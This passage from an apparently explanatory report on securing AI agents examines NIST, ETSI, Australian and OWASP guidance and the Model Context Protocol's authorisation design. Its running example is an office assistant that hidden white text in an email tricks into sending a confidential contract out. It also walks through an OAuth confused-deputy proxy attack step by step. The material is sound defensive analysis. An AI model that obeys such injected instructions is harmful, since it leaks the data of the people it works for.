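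Some of the recommended layers themselves depend on language models. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. They also propose a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. These layers may catch accidental errors, but agreement between agents is weaker protection than a fixed rule, because agents that read the same planted text can make the same mistake. The Gray Swan competition showed that this can happen even when the agents run on different models.

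### Should agents handle only low-risk tasks?

The agencies give their most restrictive advice in the introduction. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. Even for repetitive work, they suggest considering alternatives, including dropping a process that has little value. This is close to least agency, though they do not use the term.

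The advice follows from the test results on prompt injection. If nobody can eliminate the chance of a successful attack, an organisation can still limit agents to tasks where an attack would do little harm. This also protects against mistakes that involve no attacker. But much of an agent's usefulness comes from working with private mail, customer records and money, and a company that followed the advice strictly would give up most of that usefulness.

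The agencies seem to expect that many organisations won't strictly follow their advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks. They observe that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure, and much of their guidance covers high-stakes actions that a low-risk agent would never take. The advice makes most sense as a default. Organisations should start with low-risk tasks, and those that go further should extend access and autonomy in stages, with the ability to withdraw both. Until practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

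The guidance does not define "low-risk" numerically. The agencies tell each organisation to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so the people who want to use the agent set the threshold.

### What the office assistant would have to change

Applied to the office assistant, both sets of advice lead to a much smaller system.

| Part of the assistant | OWASP | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
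|---|---|---|
| Tools for the morning summary | Remove the tools for reading files and sending mail | Remove them, and approve specific versions of the mail tool |
| Inbox | Use a mail tool with no functions except reading | Limit access to the employee's own inbox and screen incoming text for instructions |
| Company files | Use the employee's access rights, never an account that can open everyone's files | Allow only the files the task needs, with a credential that expires when the job is complete |
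| Outgoing mail | Have the employee confirm each message | Require human approval under a rule that the assistant cannot change |
| Identity | Limit any authority it takes from the employee to the current task | Give it its own keys, list it in the registry and check every request |
| Records | Make its actions traceable | Log every tool call where the assistant cannot alter the log |
| Choice of task | Use an agent only where a simpler program will not do | Keep it away from sensitive mail and files |

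Suppose the company makes all these changes except the last, and a customer asks for the current price list. The employee tells the assistant to reply, and the assistant receives a credential for this task that opens only the price-list folder. It drafts the reply, and the employee checks the address and attachment before approving it. If the customer's message contains hidden white text asking for the contract, the assistant may try to fetch the contract, but the file server will deny access.

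The last row is harder to satisfy. An ordinary employee's inbox is sensitive because it contains contracts, complaints and personal details. On a strict reading of the agencies' advice, the company would have to limit the assistant to something like a mailbox for public enquiries. OWASP's recommendations would let the assistant keep its access to the employee's inbox if its tools and autonomy matched the task.

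### Which recommendations can be tested?

Some of this advice is precise enough for an assessor to check. The table gives a possible test for each of six instructions from the agencies.

| Instruction | Test | The control works if |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict agents to approved tools | Submit a call to a tool that is not on the list | The software refuses the call |
| Check authorisation at every request | Withdraw a permission while the agent is working | The next call that needs it fails |
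| Use credentials that expire with the job | Present an old credential after the job has ended | The service rejects it |
| Deny access to unregistered agents | Connect with a key missing from the registry | The connection fails |
| Require approval for high-impact actions | Submit such an action without approval | Nothing happens until a person approves it |
| Keep agents from writing to logs | Try to change an entry with the agent's credentials | The entry stays the same |

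None of these tests requires a language model. The tester can submit the tool call directly, as if an injection had already succeeded, and should get the same result every time. Attack success rates are less dependable because they vary with the model and the attacker's skill.

Other recommendations only state a goal. The agencies want agents to consider how trustworthy a data source is when making decisions, and the system to confirm that it has interpreted intent correctly before it acts. No test can show that a model will always do either. "Robust" input validation is just as hard to check unless someone specifies which inputs the system must reject.

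Least privilege and least agency fall between these groups. Infosecurity Magazine lists OWASP's mitigations for Excessive Agency as minimising the tools, their functions and their permissions, but an assessor cannot check whether these are minimal without knowing what the task requires. A written list of the access required makes that check possible. If the company records that the morning summary needs read access to one inbox, a token that also allows sending is plainly a fault. But the assessor would then be testing whether the assistant conforms to the list, and a careless list could include more access than the task needs. Booth and colleagues' question of how to establish least privilege for an agent with unpredictable actions remains open.

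OWASP's Industry Framework Crosswalk partly helps turn OWASP's risks into checkable requirements. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in established security and compliance frameworks, where assessors are used to looking for evidence.

### Is an injected action an incident?

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while organisations train and evaluate highly capable agents. The practices mainly address agents that overstep their limits without anyone telling them to. The first practice still relies on familiar controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Operators should limit an agent's access to the information, systems and tools its task requires, and route its network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations.

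The practices centre on the "SI control incident" (SI is the federal term for AI), a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's limits on its task or the operator's means of human oversight. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the same definition and explains that actions produced by a prompt injection therefore count as instructed.

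Suppose the office assistant emails the contract to the outsider during an evaluation. This could be an SI control incident if the assistant broke the operator's rules through its own error, but it falls outside the definition if the assistant was following the instructions in the white text, even though the same file went to the same address.

In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga calls this a blind spot. He is right about the definition, but it does not exclude injected agents from incident response entirely. The agencies distinguish the new category from the cybersecurity incident already defined in US law, in which a system or its information is the target. An outsider's theft of a contract fits that older category well. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its general guidance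 on incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

The distinction will be awkward to apply because investigators may not know at first why the assistant sent the file. They would have to recover the text it had read and find the instruction in it. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture prompt injection, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The Mitiga co-founder says the October practices name four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network) but leave out the identities, OAuth grants and access tokens through which a deployed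 agent acts.

A company can contain the damage before it knows the cause. Disconnecting one computer may not be enough when an agent has access to several online services, so responders also need to revoke its credentials. The areas that the workshop report lists as needing more work include credential revocation and containment based on what an agent has authority to do.

The definition could also limit what the government learns about prompt injections. Under the practices, organisations should share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, but those that apply the definition strictly would have no reason to include prompt injections. OWASP already believes that the public count of such attacks is too low.

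## Which general security controls apply to an agent's tools?

Most of the controls that an agent's tools need were already in general security catalogues before companies began to use agents. These controls work well where ordinary software can check a tool call against a fixed rule, but less well where someone has to know in advance what access an agent will need or recognise a hostile instruction in ordinary prose. NIST plans to adapt its catalogue to agents, but its project page listed no draft of the adaptation in early December 2026.

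### How a control catalogue works

US federal agencies use NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53. It groups its controls into families, so AC-6 is the sixth control in the access control family. Each control has a short statement of what the organisation must do and a discussion explaining it. Many also have enhancements, which are additions that an organisation can select separately. These are numbered in brackets, as in AC-6(8).

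An organisation starts from a baseline, a ready-made selection of the catalogue's controls in a companion volume, and adjusts it to its own systems. It also has to specify many details that NIST leaves open. For example, AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve certain actions, but the organisation decides which actions.

FedRAMP, the US government programme that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, fills in some of the blanks in security controls for its suppliers. Control AC-6(8) prevents software from running with higher privileges than the person using it, but leaves blank which software this covers. FedRAMP's *Access Control* specifies all software apart from explicitly documented exceptions.

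Such entries can determine whether a control works. AC-6(8) addresses the fault in Tymshare's compiler, which had permissions that Tymshare's customers lacked. But FedRAMP's entry allows documented exceptions, so Tymshare could have exempted the compiler and still lost its billing records.

### What the agent may reach

*Access enforcement (AC-3)* requires a system to enforce approved permissions whenever a user, or a process acting on a user's behalf, tries to access information or resources. The mail and file servers must therefore check each request from the office assistant and refuse any that the assistant's permissions do not cover.

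The control is based on the assumption that a process acting for a user does what the user wants. The assistant is a confused deputy when it obeys the white text, and AC-3 does not prevent this because it checks only whether the assistant is authorized. AC-6(8) does not help either, because the assistant has exactly the employee's privileges and the outsider does not count as its user.

Where the assistant can send the contract depends on the company's access policy. A discretionary policy, AC-3(4), lets anyone who may read a file pass it on, so an assistant that can open the contract can send it anywhere. A mandatory policy, AC-3(3), prevents a process that has read the contract from passing it to an unauthorised recipient or changing the rules to allow it. NIST considers mandatory policies most applicable to classified and other controlled government information. To use one, an ordinary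 company would first have to decide who may receive each of its files.

*Least privilege (AC-6)* allows only the access that users and their processes need for assigned tasks. NIST suggests creating extra accounts and roles where necessary. The company could therefore give the assistant one account that can only read the inbox, for the morning summary, and another for replies.

This assumes that somebody knows the tasks in advance. AC-3(12) depends on the same assumption, because it requires an application to declare at installation which functions it needs, much as a phone app requests access to the camera or contacts. The system blocks everything else, and someone must approve later changes. An assistant that only summarises mail could declare just the mail access it needs. A general assistant would have to declare access for everything an employee might ask, and a system that enforced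 the control correctly would allow nearly all of it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this difficulty in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* from the point of view of Perplexity, a company that runs agents for millions of users. An agent chooses its next tool based on the results of the last one, and it often needs broad access to files, databases and credentials to be useful. Designers could stop untrusted text from influencing the sequence of tool calls, but current methods require them to define the legitimate sequences first. Li and colleagues regard this as an open problem for agents that accept any request.

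*Least functionality (CM-7)* requires organisations to configure systems to provide only essential capabilities, and to prohibit or restrict the rest. Unlike AC-6, which limits who may use a function, CM-7 removes the function. An assistant that only writes summaries would therefore have no tool for sending mail. OWASP recommends the same remedy for excessive functionality.

CM-7 depends on an administrator being able to list a system's functions and switch them off one by one. That works for a mail tool with separate functions for reading and sending, but not for a tool that runs any code the model writes. Such a tool is a single entry on the list, yet it may be able to read files, contact websites and send mail. The administrator instead has to restrict the environment where the code runs. Li and colleagues recommend running agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments where fixed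 policies control access to anything outside.

### Why harmful text can pass a filter

*Input validation (SI-10)* requires checks that inputs match their specified format and content, such as length, character set or range of values. A program can reject a date of birth that contains a fragment of SQL because no valid date contains SQL. But the body of an email can contain any text, so an instruction to find the contract passes the same checks as a request for the price list. An enhancement on injection, SI-10(6), recommends parameterised interfaces, which work for databases but are not available for language models.

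A company could add a detector trained to recognise injections, but Li and colleagues warn that false alarms outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 of a company's 100,000 emails contain an injection, and a detector catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless messages. If the company discards every flagged message, it loses about 1,000 genuine emails to stop nine attacks. Agents make the problem worse because they read so much harmless material, and every check slows them down.

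SI-10 is more useful when the company applies it to the model's tool calls. A call to send mail has separate fields for the recipient and attachment, so software can compare the recipient with a customer list and refuse any attachment from outside the price-list folder. Li and colleagues recommend such checks, along with lists of permitted tools and limits on how often an agent may take sensitive actions. The checks work even if the white text has deceived the model. But they only catch harmful calls that look different from legitimate ones, so an attacker who is already on the customer list would pass the recipient check.

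*Information flow enforcement (AC-4)* controls where information may travel, as distinct from who may access it. The company could have a rule that nothing from the contracts folder leaves its network. NIST's enhancements describe several ways to apply such a rule:

- AC-4(1) compares labels, so a Top Secret file cannot go to a destination labelled Secret.
- AC-4(8) filters data by features such as file type, length, particular words or hidden content.
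- AC-4(9) brings in a person where no automatic rule can decide.
- AC-4(14) restricts transfers between security domains to fully specified formats.

A filter for hidden content might catch an instruction hidden in white type, but an outsider could write the same instruction in black, since an employee who asks an agent to summarise a message may never open it. NIST recognised the limits of filtering before agents became common. Its discussion of AC-4(8) classes written language as unstructured data, and it is hard to write rules about the sensitivity or permitted flows of such data. AC-4(14) avoids the problem by allowing no free text through. A reader component that passes on only a message number and a category would meet this control.

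Labels fail for a different reason, which is that information does not stay attached to its label when a model processes it. The model reads the contract and a stranger's email in one context and then writes new text. If the assistant quotes the contract's prices in a reply, the server has no labelled file to stop. Software could prevent this leak by giving every reply the strictest label of anything the model has read. However, the assistant could then no longer answer outsiders after opening the contract until it started again with an empty context, which employees would find irritating.

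Most of AC-4's enhancements come from systems that move information between networks of different classification. NIST noted in 2020 that ordinary commercial products generally lacked these capabilities, so a company that selected them for its assistant might have to build much of the software itself.

### Proving who acted

*Non-repudiation (AU-10)* requires irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a process acting for that individual, performed certain actions. NIST's examples include sending an email, signing a contract and approving a procurement request. The usual evidence is a digital signature or a message receipt. The company could have the assistant sign everything it sends with its own key and record which employee it was working for.

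After the theft, the signature would prove that the assistant sent the contract under the employee's authority, but not that she asked it to. AU-10 is based on the assumption that whoever performs an action is responsible for it, so the signature could make an innocent employee look guilty. The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, has told NIST that records of agents' transactions must clearly separate what the person intended from what the agent did, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. NIST's agent identity project is considering how to record the identities of both the person and the agent.

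AU-10(1) partly helps, because it requires the system to bind information to the identity of whoever produced it. If the assistant's log also recorded who wrote each text in the context before each tool call, investigators could see that a stranger's email came shortly before the assistant sent out the contract. They would still have to read the email to establish that it caused the theft.

### NIST's unfinished guidance for agents

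An overlay for agents could keep all six controls, fill in some of their blanks and explain where the usual assumptions don't hold for an agent. The entries below are examples for the office assistant and don't come from NIST.

| Control | What the organisation must specify | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Actions that two people must approve | Sending a signed contract outside the company |
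| AC-4(9), human review | Flows that a person must check | Any attachment addressed to an outsider |
| AC-6(8), privilege levels | Software that must not exceed its user's privileges | The assistant and every tool it calls |
| CM-7, least functionality | Essential capabilities | For the morning summary, reading one inbox |
| SI-10, input validation | Inputs to check | The recipient and attachment in each call to the mail tool |
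| AU-10, non-repudiation | Actions that need proof | Opening contracts and sending mail |

In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper for its AI overlays, then called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). The paper proposed five overlays, two of them for agents. In January 2026, NIST released an annotated outline for one of the other three, on predictive AI (models that forecast or classify). It renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026 but did not change the earlier documents. On 2 December 2026, the project page still listed only the concept paper and the predictive AI outline, so agencies and assessors did not yet have even a draft agent overlay to use.

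NIST is also preparing broader guidance on AI and cyber security. On 16 December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* as IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, such as each user having only the access they need. Controls specify what the organisation must do to achieve those outcomes. One of the profile's three focus areas covers the risks of bringing AI systems into an organisation, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. Comments closed in January 2026, and NIST planned to release an initial public draft later that year.

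The work most specific to agents began on 12 January 2026, when NIST published *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, which invited comments until 9 March. CAISI asked about risks that arise from connecting a model's outputs to software, and set aside familiar flaws such as faulty authentication. It named three sources of risk: hostile data, including indirect prompt injection; insecure models, such as those an attacker has corrupted through their training data; and models that take harmful actions without any attacker. It also asked where existing cyber security methods might fall short and how operators could limit and monitor an agent's access.

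In February, CAISI launched NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a wider programme that draws on the answers. Its three parts are supporting industry-led standards, encouraging open protocols, and funding research into agent identity and security testing. Under the first, NIST plans to analyse gaps in current standards and write voluntary guidelines. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) points out that voluntary guidelines often still influence procurement and regulators' expectations.

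### ETSI's baseline requirements

ETSI, a European standards body, has a baseline for AI security, but it has no separate provisions for agents. ETSI published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles that run from design to disposal. It adopted a revised version as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

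ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) mentions indirect prompt injection only in its introduction, as one of the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software. But provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to design AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks. The standard defines these as attempts to manipulate a model through specially crafted inputs, a definition that covers the white text.

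Nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, so if "withstand" means that no injection may ever change the model's behaviour, no current system complies. A more workable reading is that an injection must not defeat the system as a whole, and an assistant could meet that by having no access to the contract. ETSI accepts that AI systems will remain riskier than other systems after an organisation has applied controls. Provision 5.1.3-2 requires developers who find a threat they cannot resolve to tell the organisation operating the system, which must then tell its users. A strict assessor could therefore ask whether anyone had warned the employee that a stranger's email might redirect her assistant.

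The standard addresses tools more directly in provision 5.1.2-6, which requires developers and operators to ensure that an AI system's permissions on other systems are "only provided as required for functionality" and that the risks of those permissions have been assessed. The provision covers internal and external systems, so it applies to the assistant's access to the mail server and the company files.

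The ETSI provision sets a looser limit than AC-6, the least privilege control in SP 800-53, because it ties access to what the system does in general rather than to assigned tasks. If answering customers is one of the assistant's functions, a permanent permission to send mail could satisfy the provision even while the assistant is only writing the morning summary. The phrase "least privilege" appears in the ETSI standard only in a provision on the environments where developers build and tune models.

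Several other provisions would limit or reveal an attack on the assistant:

- Developers must manage the risks of models with unnecessary functions, such as a model that can process images in a system that uses only text.
- Where an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk, it must build and maintain technical measures that make the oversight effective.
- Operators must log the actions of both the system and its users. Analysing those logs for signs of an attack is only a recommendation.

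### Do agents need new controls?

Industry groups disagreed in their responses to CAISI's request. The Cybersecurity Coalition, a second industry group, told NIST that agents are an evolution of AI rather than a new paradigm, according to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The Coalition said that NIST already has a solid baseline for protecting software and AI, and that new work should build on it and focus on what makes agents different. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also favour existing frameworks.

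Li and colleagues argue that many existing mechanisms suit agents poorly because they were designed for people. A company can give an employee enough access to do serious damage because most employees act in good faith, fear being caught, and work fairly slowly. An agent may forward hundreds of files before anyone reads the log. Li and colleagues therefore want new ways of describing what an agent may do, and say that least privilege itself needs adapting to software whose behaviour changes from task to task.

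The two responses differ less than they seem to. Perplexity wants every agent to have at least one layer of enforcement in conventional code, using familiar measures such as lists of permitted tools, and accepts that Saltzer and Schroeder's principles should still guide designers. The coalition admits that agents break some traditional assumptions because they chain actions across many systems, and it wants organisations to examine an agent's permissions and connections together. Neither respondent is neutral, since Perplexity sells agents and the coalition represents companies that build and secure them.

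SP 800-53 already covers part of the research direction that Perplexity proposes. Li and colleagues doubt that companies can write and maintain very detailed permissions for agents. They suggest granting access by role, as companies do for staff, and limiting the total risk an agent may run. Under such a limit, the assistant might lose the ability to send mail after reading both a stranger's message and a confidential file. In SP 800-53, AC-3(7) covers access by role and AC-4(3) allows the rules on information flow to change with conditions, but the catalogue has no method for calculating how much risk a stranger's email adds.

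Existing controls seem sufficient for an agent with a narrow job. For example, a company can list the few tools that a summary-only assistant needs, remove the others and check every call. The argument is weaker in practice because NIST has not yet written its agent overlays, so each organisation must work out for itself what to list.

AC-6 and AC-4 are not enough for a general assistant. AC-6 gives the assistant's operator no way to specify the access for a task that nobody has yet requested, and AC-4 cannot track the contract's contents once the model has paraphrased them. Changing the organization-defined parameters in these controls will not solve either problem.

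## How does the Model Context Protocol limit what an agent can do?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) limits an agent mainly through access tokens. A server that applies the protocol's authorisation rules refuses any request without a token for that server, and it can refuse calls that go beyond the token's scopes. MCP does not determine what a scope covers, whom an agent may write to, or whether a person approves a message before the agent sends it. MCP also lets developers leave out authorisation.

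Anthropic, which created MCP, reports in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that developers download the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month. Each revision is named for its date, and the current one, 2026-07-28, is the fifth.

### Hosts, clients, servers and tools

In the Model Context Protocol, the host is the application the employee uses, in this case the office assistant. The host works with the model and creates a separate client, or connector, for each server. A server is a program that offers tools and data, and it may run on the employee's computer or elsewhere. The assistant might use a mail server with one tool for reading messages and another for sending them, and a file server with a tool for opening company files.

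When the model proposes a tool call, the host passes it to the right client, which sends it to the server to be carried out. Both the host and the server can therefore refuse a call. The host also controls which connections exist, handles consent, and adds the results from every server to the model's context.

Under MCP's design principles, a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This stops a mail server from reading a contract held by a file server. It does little against instructions hidden in a document as white text, because the host passes that text to the model. The model can then request the contract from the file server and pass it to the mail server to send, even though neither server can see the other.

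Requirements in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) follow a convention common in internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, and MAY marks an option. The words carry these meanings only in capitals. The MCP overview states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, so it does not mark an absolute requirement under the convention. The same page states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and says only that developers SHOULD build robust consent flows.

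### Where authorisation applies

The Model Context Protocol's authorisation specification states that "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations." Servers that support authorisation and communicate over HTTP SHOULD follow the specification.

The opposite rule applies to many local servers, which a host starts on the same computer and exchanges text with over standard input and output (STDIO), the basic channels between a program and whatever launched it. These servers "SHOULD NOT follow this specification, and instead retrieve credentials from the environment", the set of values a program receives when it starts. Those values often include a key that somebody has pasted into a settings file. If the key gives access to the whole mailbox, the server has that access too. The employee sees no consent page, and MCP supplies no scopes to narrow the access.

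### The authorisation flow

Suppose the assistant's mail server is remote and supports authorisation, and the employee asks for her first morning summary. The scope names in this example are invented, because each server's operator chooses its own.

1. *Refusal.* The client asks the mail server for today's messages without a token. The server answers with HTTP status 401, which means that authorisation is missing or invalid. The reply SHOULD also name the scope the request needs, here `mail:read`.
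2. *Discovery.* The client fetches a document about the mail server, which names the authorisation server that issues its tokens. It then fetches the authorisation server's own details, including the addresses for signing in and for collecting tokens.
3. *Identification.* The client needs an ID that the authorisation server will recognise. It can use one arranged in advance, give the address of a web document that describes it, or register on the spot.
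4. *Consent.* The client opens the authorisation server's page in the employee's browser, with a request that names both the mail server and the scope. She signs in and agrees.
5. *Token.* The authorisation server sends her browser back to the client with a temporary code. The client exchanges the code for an access token, and has to prove that it is the program that began the process, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.
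6. *Use.* The client repeats its original request with the token attached. It must attach the token to every later request too, and the mail server must validate it.
7. *A further scope.* Later, the employee asks the assistant to answer a customer. The mail server refuses the call with status 403 and names `mail:send` as the missing scope. The client asks for a new token that covers both scopes, the employee approves the addition in her browser, and the client tries the call again.

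The checks in step 6 follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, because the server does not rely on having accepted the client earlier.

Discovery creates its own risk because the client follows addresses from a server that is not yet trusted. A malicious server could supply the address of a machine inside the company's network, or the address where cloud computers get their credentials, and then learn what was there from the client's error messages. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients refuse private network addresses, including when a harmless-looking address redirects to one.

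### A token for one server

In steps 4 and 5, the client MUST include a `resource` parameter identifying the server where it intends to use the token. The authorisation server can then record that server in the token as its audience. Every MCP server MUST check that it is the intended audience of any token it receives.

Suppose the employee also connects the assistant to a free note-taking server run by an attacker. The attacker receives a valid token for the note-taking server and tries it on the mail server. The mail server refuses the token because its audience is the note-taking server. Without this audience check, an attacker running any server the employee had connected might be able to open her inbox.

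Audience binding depends on the authorisation server, which may ignore the `resource` parameter. The Model Context Protocol's November 2025 revision acknowledged this limit, and clients must still send the parameter so that support can grow. Binding also doesn't stop a thief who steals the mail server's own token, because anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. It doesn't stop the white-text attack either, because the assistant presents the right token to the right server when it sends the contract.

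MCP also forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards the client's token to another service. Servers must accept only tokens for their own resources and "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". If the mail server relies on a cloud provider to store the messages, it needs a separate token for that provider, even though forwarding the client's token would be the easiest design. In one arrangement that Stack Overflow (2026) describes, the authorisation server creates a new token that records the resource, the client and the MCP server, so the provider can take all three into account.

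The Model Context Protocol's security advice gives several reasons for the ban. The provider's log might attribute requests to the wrong program, which would make the theft of the contract harder to investigate. A client whose token works directly at the provider could bypass the mail server's limits on how many messages the client may read. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one service can use the token at the others.

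### The confused deputy in a proxy server

Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing records because it used its own authority on a customer's behalf. An MCP proxy server, which connects many clients to one outside service, can make a similar mistake in handling a user's consent. Suppose the company's file server is a proxy for a cloud storage provider and sends the provider the same client ID, whichever client is using it.

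1. The employee connects the assistant through the proxy. The provider asks whether she wants to give the proxy access, and she agrees. The provider stores a cookie in her browser to remember her answer.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own website as the return address.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts the authorisation flow for the new client. She clicks on it.
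4. The provider recognises the proxy's ID, finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
5. The provider sends an authorisation code to the proxy. The proxy then creates a code of its own and sends it to the return address on file, which is the attacker's website.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and can use the storage service as the employee.

The attack requires a fixed client ID, open registration of new clients, a consent cookie, and a proxy that doesn't ask for consent separately for each client. The operator often cannot change the client ID or the cookie. The provider may not let the proxy's clients register individually, and the cookie belongs to the provider.

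MCP's rules therefore focus on the last condition. A proxy MUST record which clients each user has approved and check that record before it sends the user to the provider. Its own consent page MUST name the client, list the scopes and show the return address. The employee would then have seen an unfamiliar program, with an unfamiliar return address, requesting access to the company's files. She might still have approved the request, but she would have had a chance to refuse it.

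No language model takes part in this attack, so better resistance to prompt injection would not prevent it.

### Broad and narrow grants

Under the Model Context Protocol's authorisation specification, clients SHOULD request only the scopes they need for their intended operations. A server can publish a list of scopes, which is meant to contain the minimum for basic functions. The client requests any further scopes through the step-up authorisation in step 7.

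A careless operator can defeat this arrangement without violating a MUST requirement. If the refusal in step 1 names no scope, the client SHOULD request every scope on the published list, and some operators may list every scope. If there is no list either, the client omits the scope parameter from its request. The Model Context Protocol's November 2025 text justified requesting every listed scope by explaining that general-purpose clients rarely know which scopes matter, so the user and the authorisation server could decide during consent. The current text keeps the rule but omits this explanation.

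Three possible grants for the office assistant show how much the choice matters:

- *Broad*: `mail:read`, `mail:send` and `mail:delete` on the mail server, and `files:read` and `files:write` on the file server.
- *Narrow*: `mail:read` on the mail server, and no token for the file server.
- *Narrow, after step-up*: `mail:read` and `mail:send` on the mail server, and `pricelist:read` on the file server.

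Each grant needs one token per server. Assume that the mail scopes cover only the employee's own account.

| Call | Broad | Narrow | Narrow, after step-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read this morning's messages | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read last year's messages | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete a message | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Open the price list | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
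| Open the contract in the company files | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Overwrite a company file | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Send the price list to the customer | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Send text from the inbox to the outsider | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |

With the narrow grant, the theft fails even if the model follows the instructions in the white text. After the step-up, the file server still protects the contract, but the assistant can now copy a private message from the inbox and send it to the outsider, because `mail:send` covers every address. If a colleague emailed the contract to the employee, the assistant can send that copy too.

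The white text can also trigger the step-up. If the assistant has only the narrow grant and the model obeys the instruction to send a message, the mail server refuses and names `mail:send` as the missing scope. A client acting for a user SHOULD then request that scope, so the employee, who wanted only a summary, sees a page asking whether the assistant may send mail. An alert employee would be suspicious, but the consent request contains the scope and the server's address without the message's text or recipient, so the page cannot show her what would be sent. If she agrees, the client repeats the call the attacker prompted.

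Scopes also accumulate. When a client asks for a further scope, it requests the earlier ones again so that the new token keeps the permissions other operations need. The flow has no step for giving up a scope when a task ends. The day after the assistant answers one customer, it may be summarising strangers' email with a token that can still send email. OWASP's separate list on MCP includes this growth as its own risk, *MCP02:2025*. The entry advises organisations to revalidate the permissions of long-running or recurring tasks, and to require approval before any temporary increase for riskier actions. A host could also discard the wider token after sending the reply and go back to the narrow one, but replying to the next customer would then require another consent page.

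### What the protocol leaves to developers

Operators decide what scopes mean. On one server `files:read` might cover a single folder, and on another the whole company's archive. MCP requires servers to recognise when a broad scope includes a narrower one. It also lets them choose the required scope based on a request's details, which partly addresses the problem in the last row of the table. The mail server could require one scope for writing to colleagues and another for writing to anyone else, but its operator doesn't have to do this.

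Another option is to limit a tool's arguments, such as the recipient of a message. Each tool has an input schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts, which can restrict the recipient to listed addresses. But the developer of a general mail server cannot know who a particular company's customers are, so the company would have to configure the server or add a check in the host or in a gateway, which is software that inspects traffic on its way to the server. Gateways have become easier to build. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, each HTTP request now carries the operation and the tool's name in its headers, and servers reject requests where the headers and the body disagree. The maintainers wanted this for routing traffic, but a company could use it to block every call to the sending tool. To check recipients, the gateway would usually have to read the body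 as well.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and does not prescribe how users interact with them. It recommends, but does not require, human oversight, saying there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. This is weaker than requiring a human to approve each call. A developer could argue that a stop button is enough, but the employee would have only a moment to press it before the contract was sent.

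### Tool annotations are only hints

A server can attach annotations to its tools, which are labels describing each tool's behavior to the host. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) lists four properties that annotations describe: whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool reaches beyond its local environment. A host might use these annotations to run read-only tools immediately and ask the employee before running destructive ones.

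The server writes these labels about itself, and MCP does not verify them. A malicious server could mark a tool that sends files as read-only, and a host that relied on the label would skip the confirmation. Hosts should therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. (Attackers can misuse the written descriptions of tools too, which is a matter for the review of an agent's permissions.)

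Even accurate labels on individual tools don't show the risk of combining them. The assistant's tools for reading mail and opening files are both read-only and would be accurately labeled that way, but they become dangerous in the same session as a tool that sends mail. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session and no single server can describe it. It adds that a single injected instruction could cause an agent with unrestricted command-line access to leak data, whether or not the command-line tool came through MCP.

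They also quote a reader's proposal for labels that would show whether a tool reads private data, sees untrusted content or can send data out. Once untrusted content had entered the context, the host would never allow all three in one run. This would stop the theft of the contract but also hold up the reply to the customer, as would the rule of dropping a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text. The community has filed five proposals for new annotations, and the working group on the subject still lists how annotations relate to trust and human approval as an open question.

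### Elicitation

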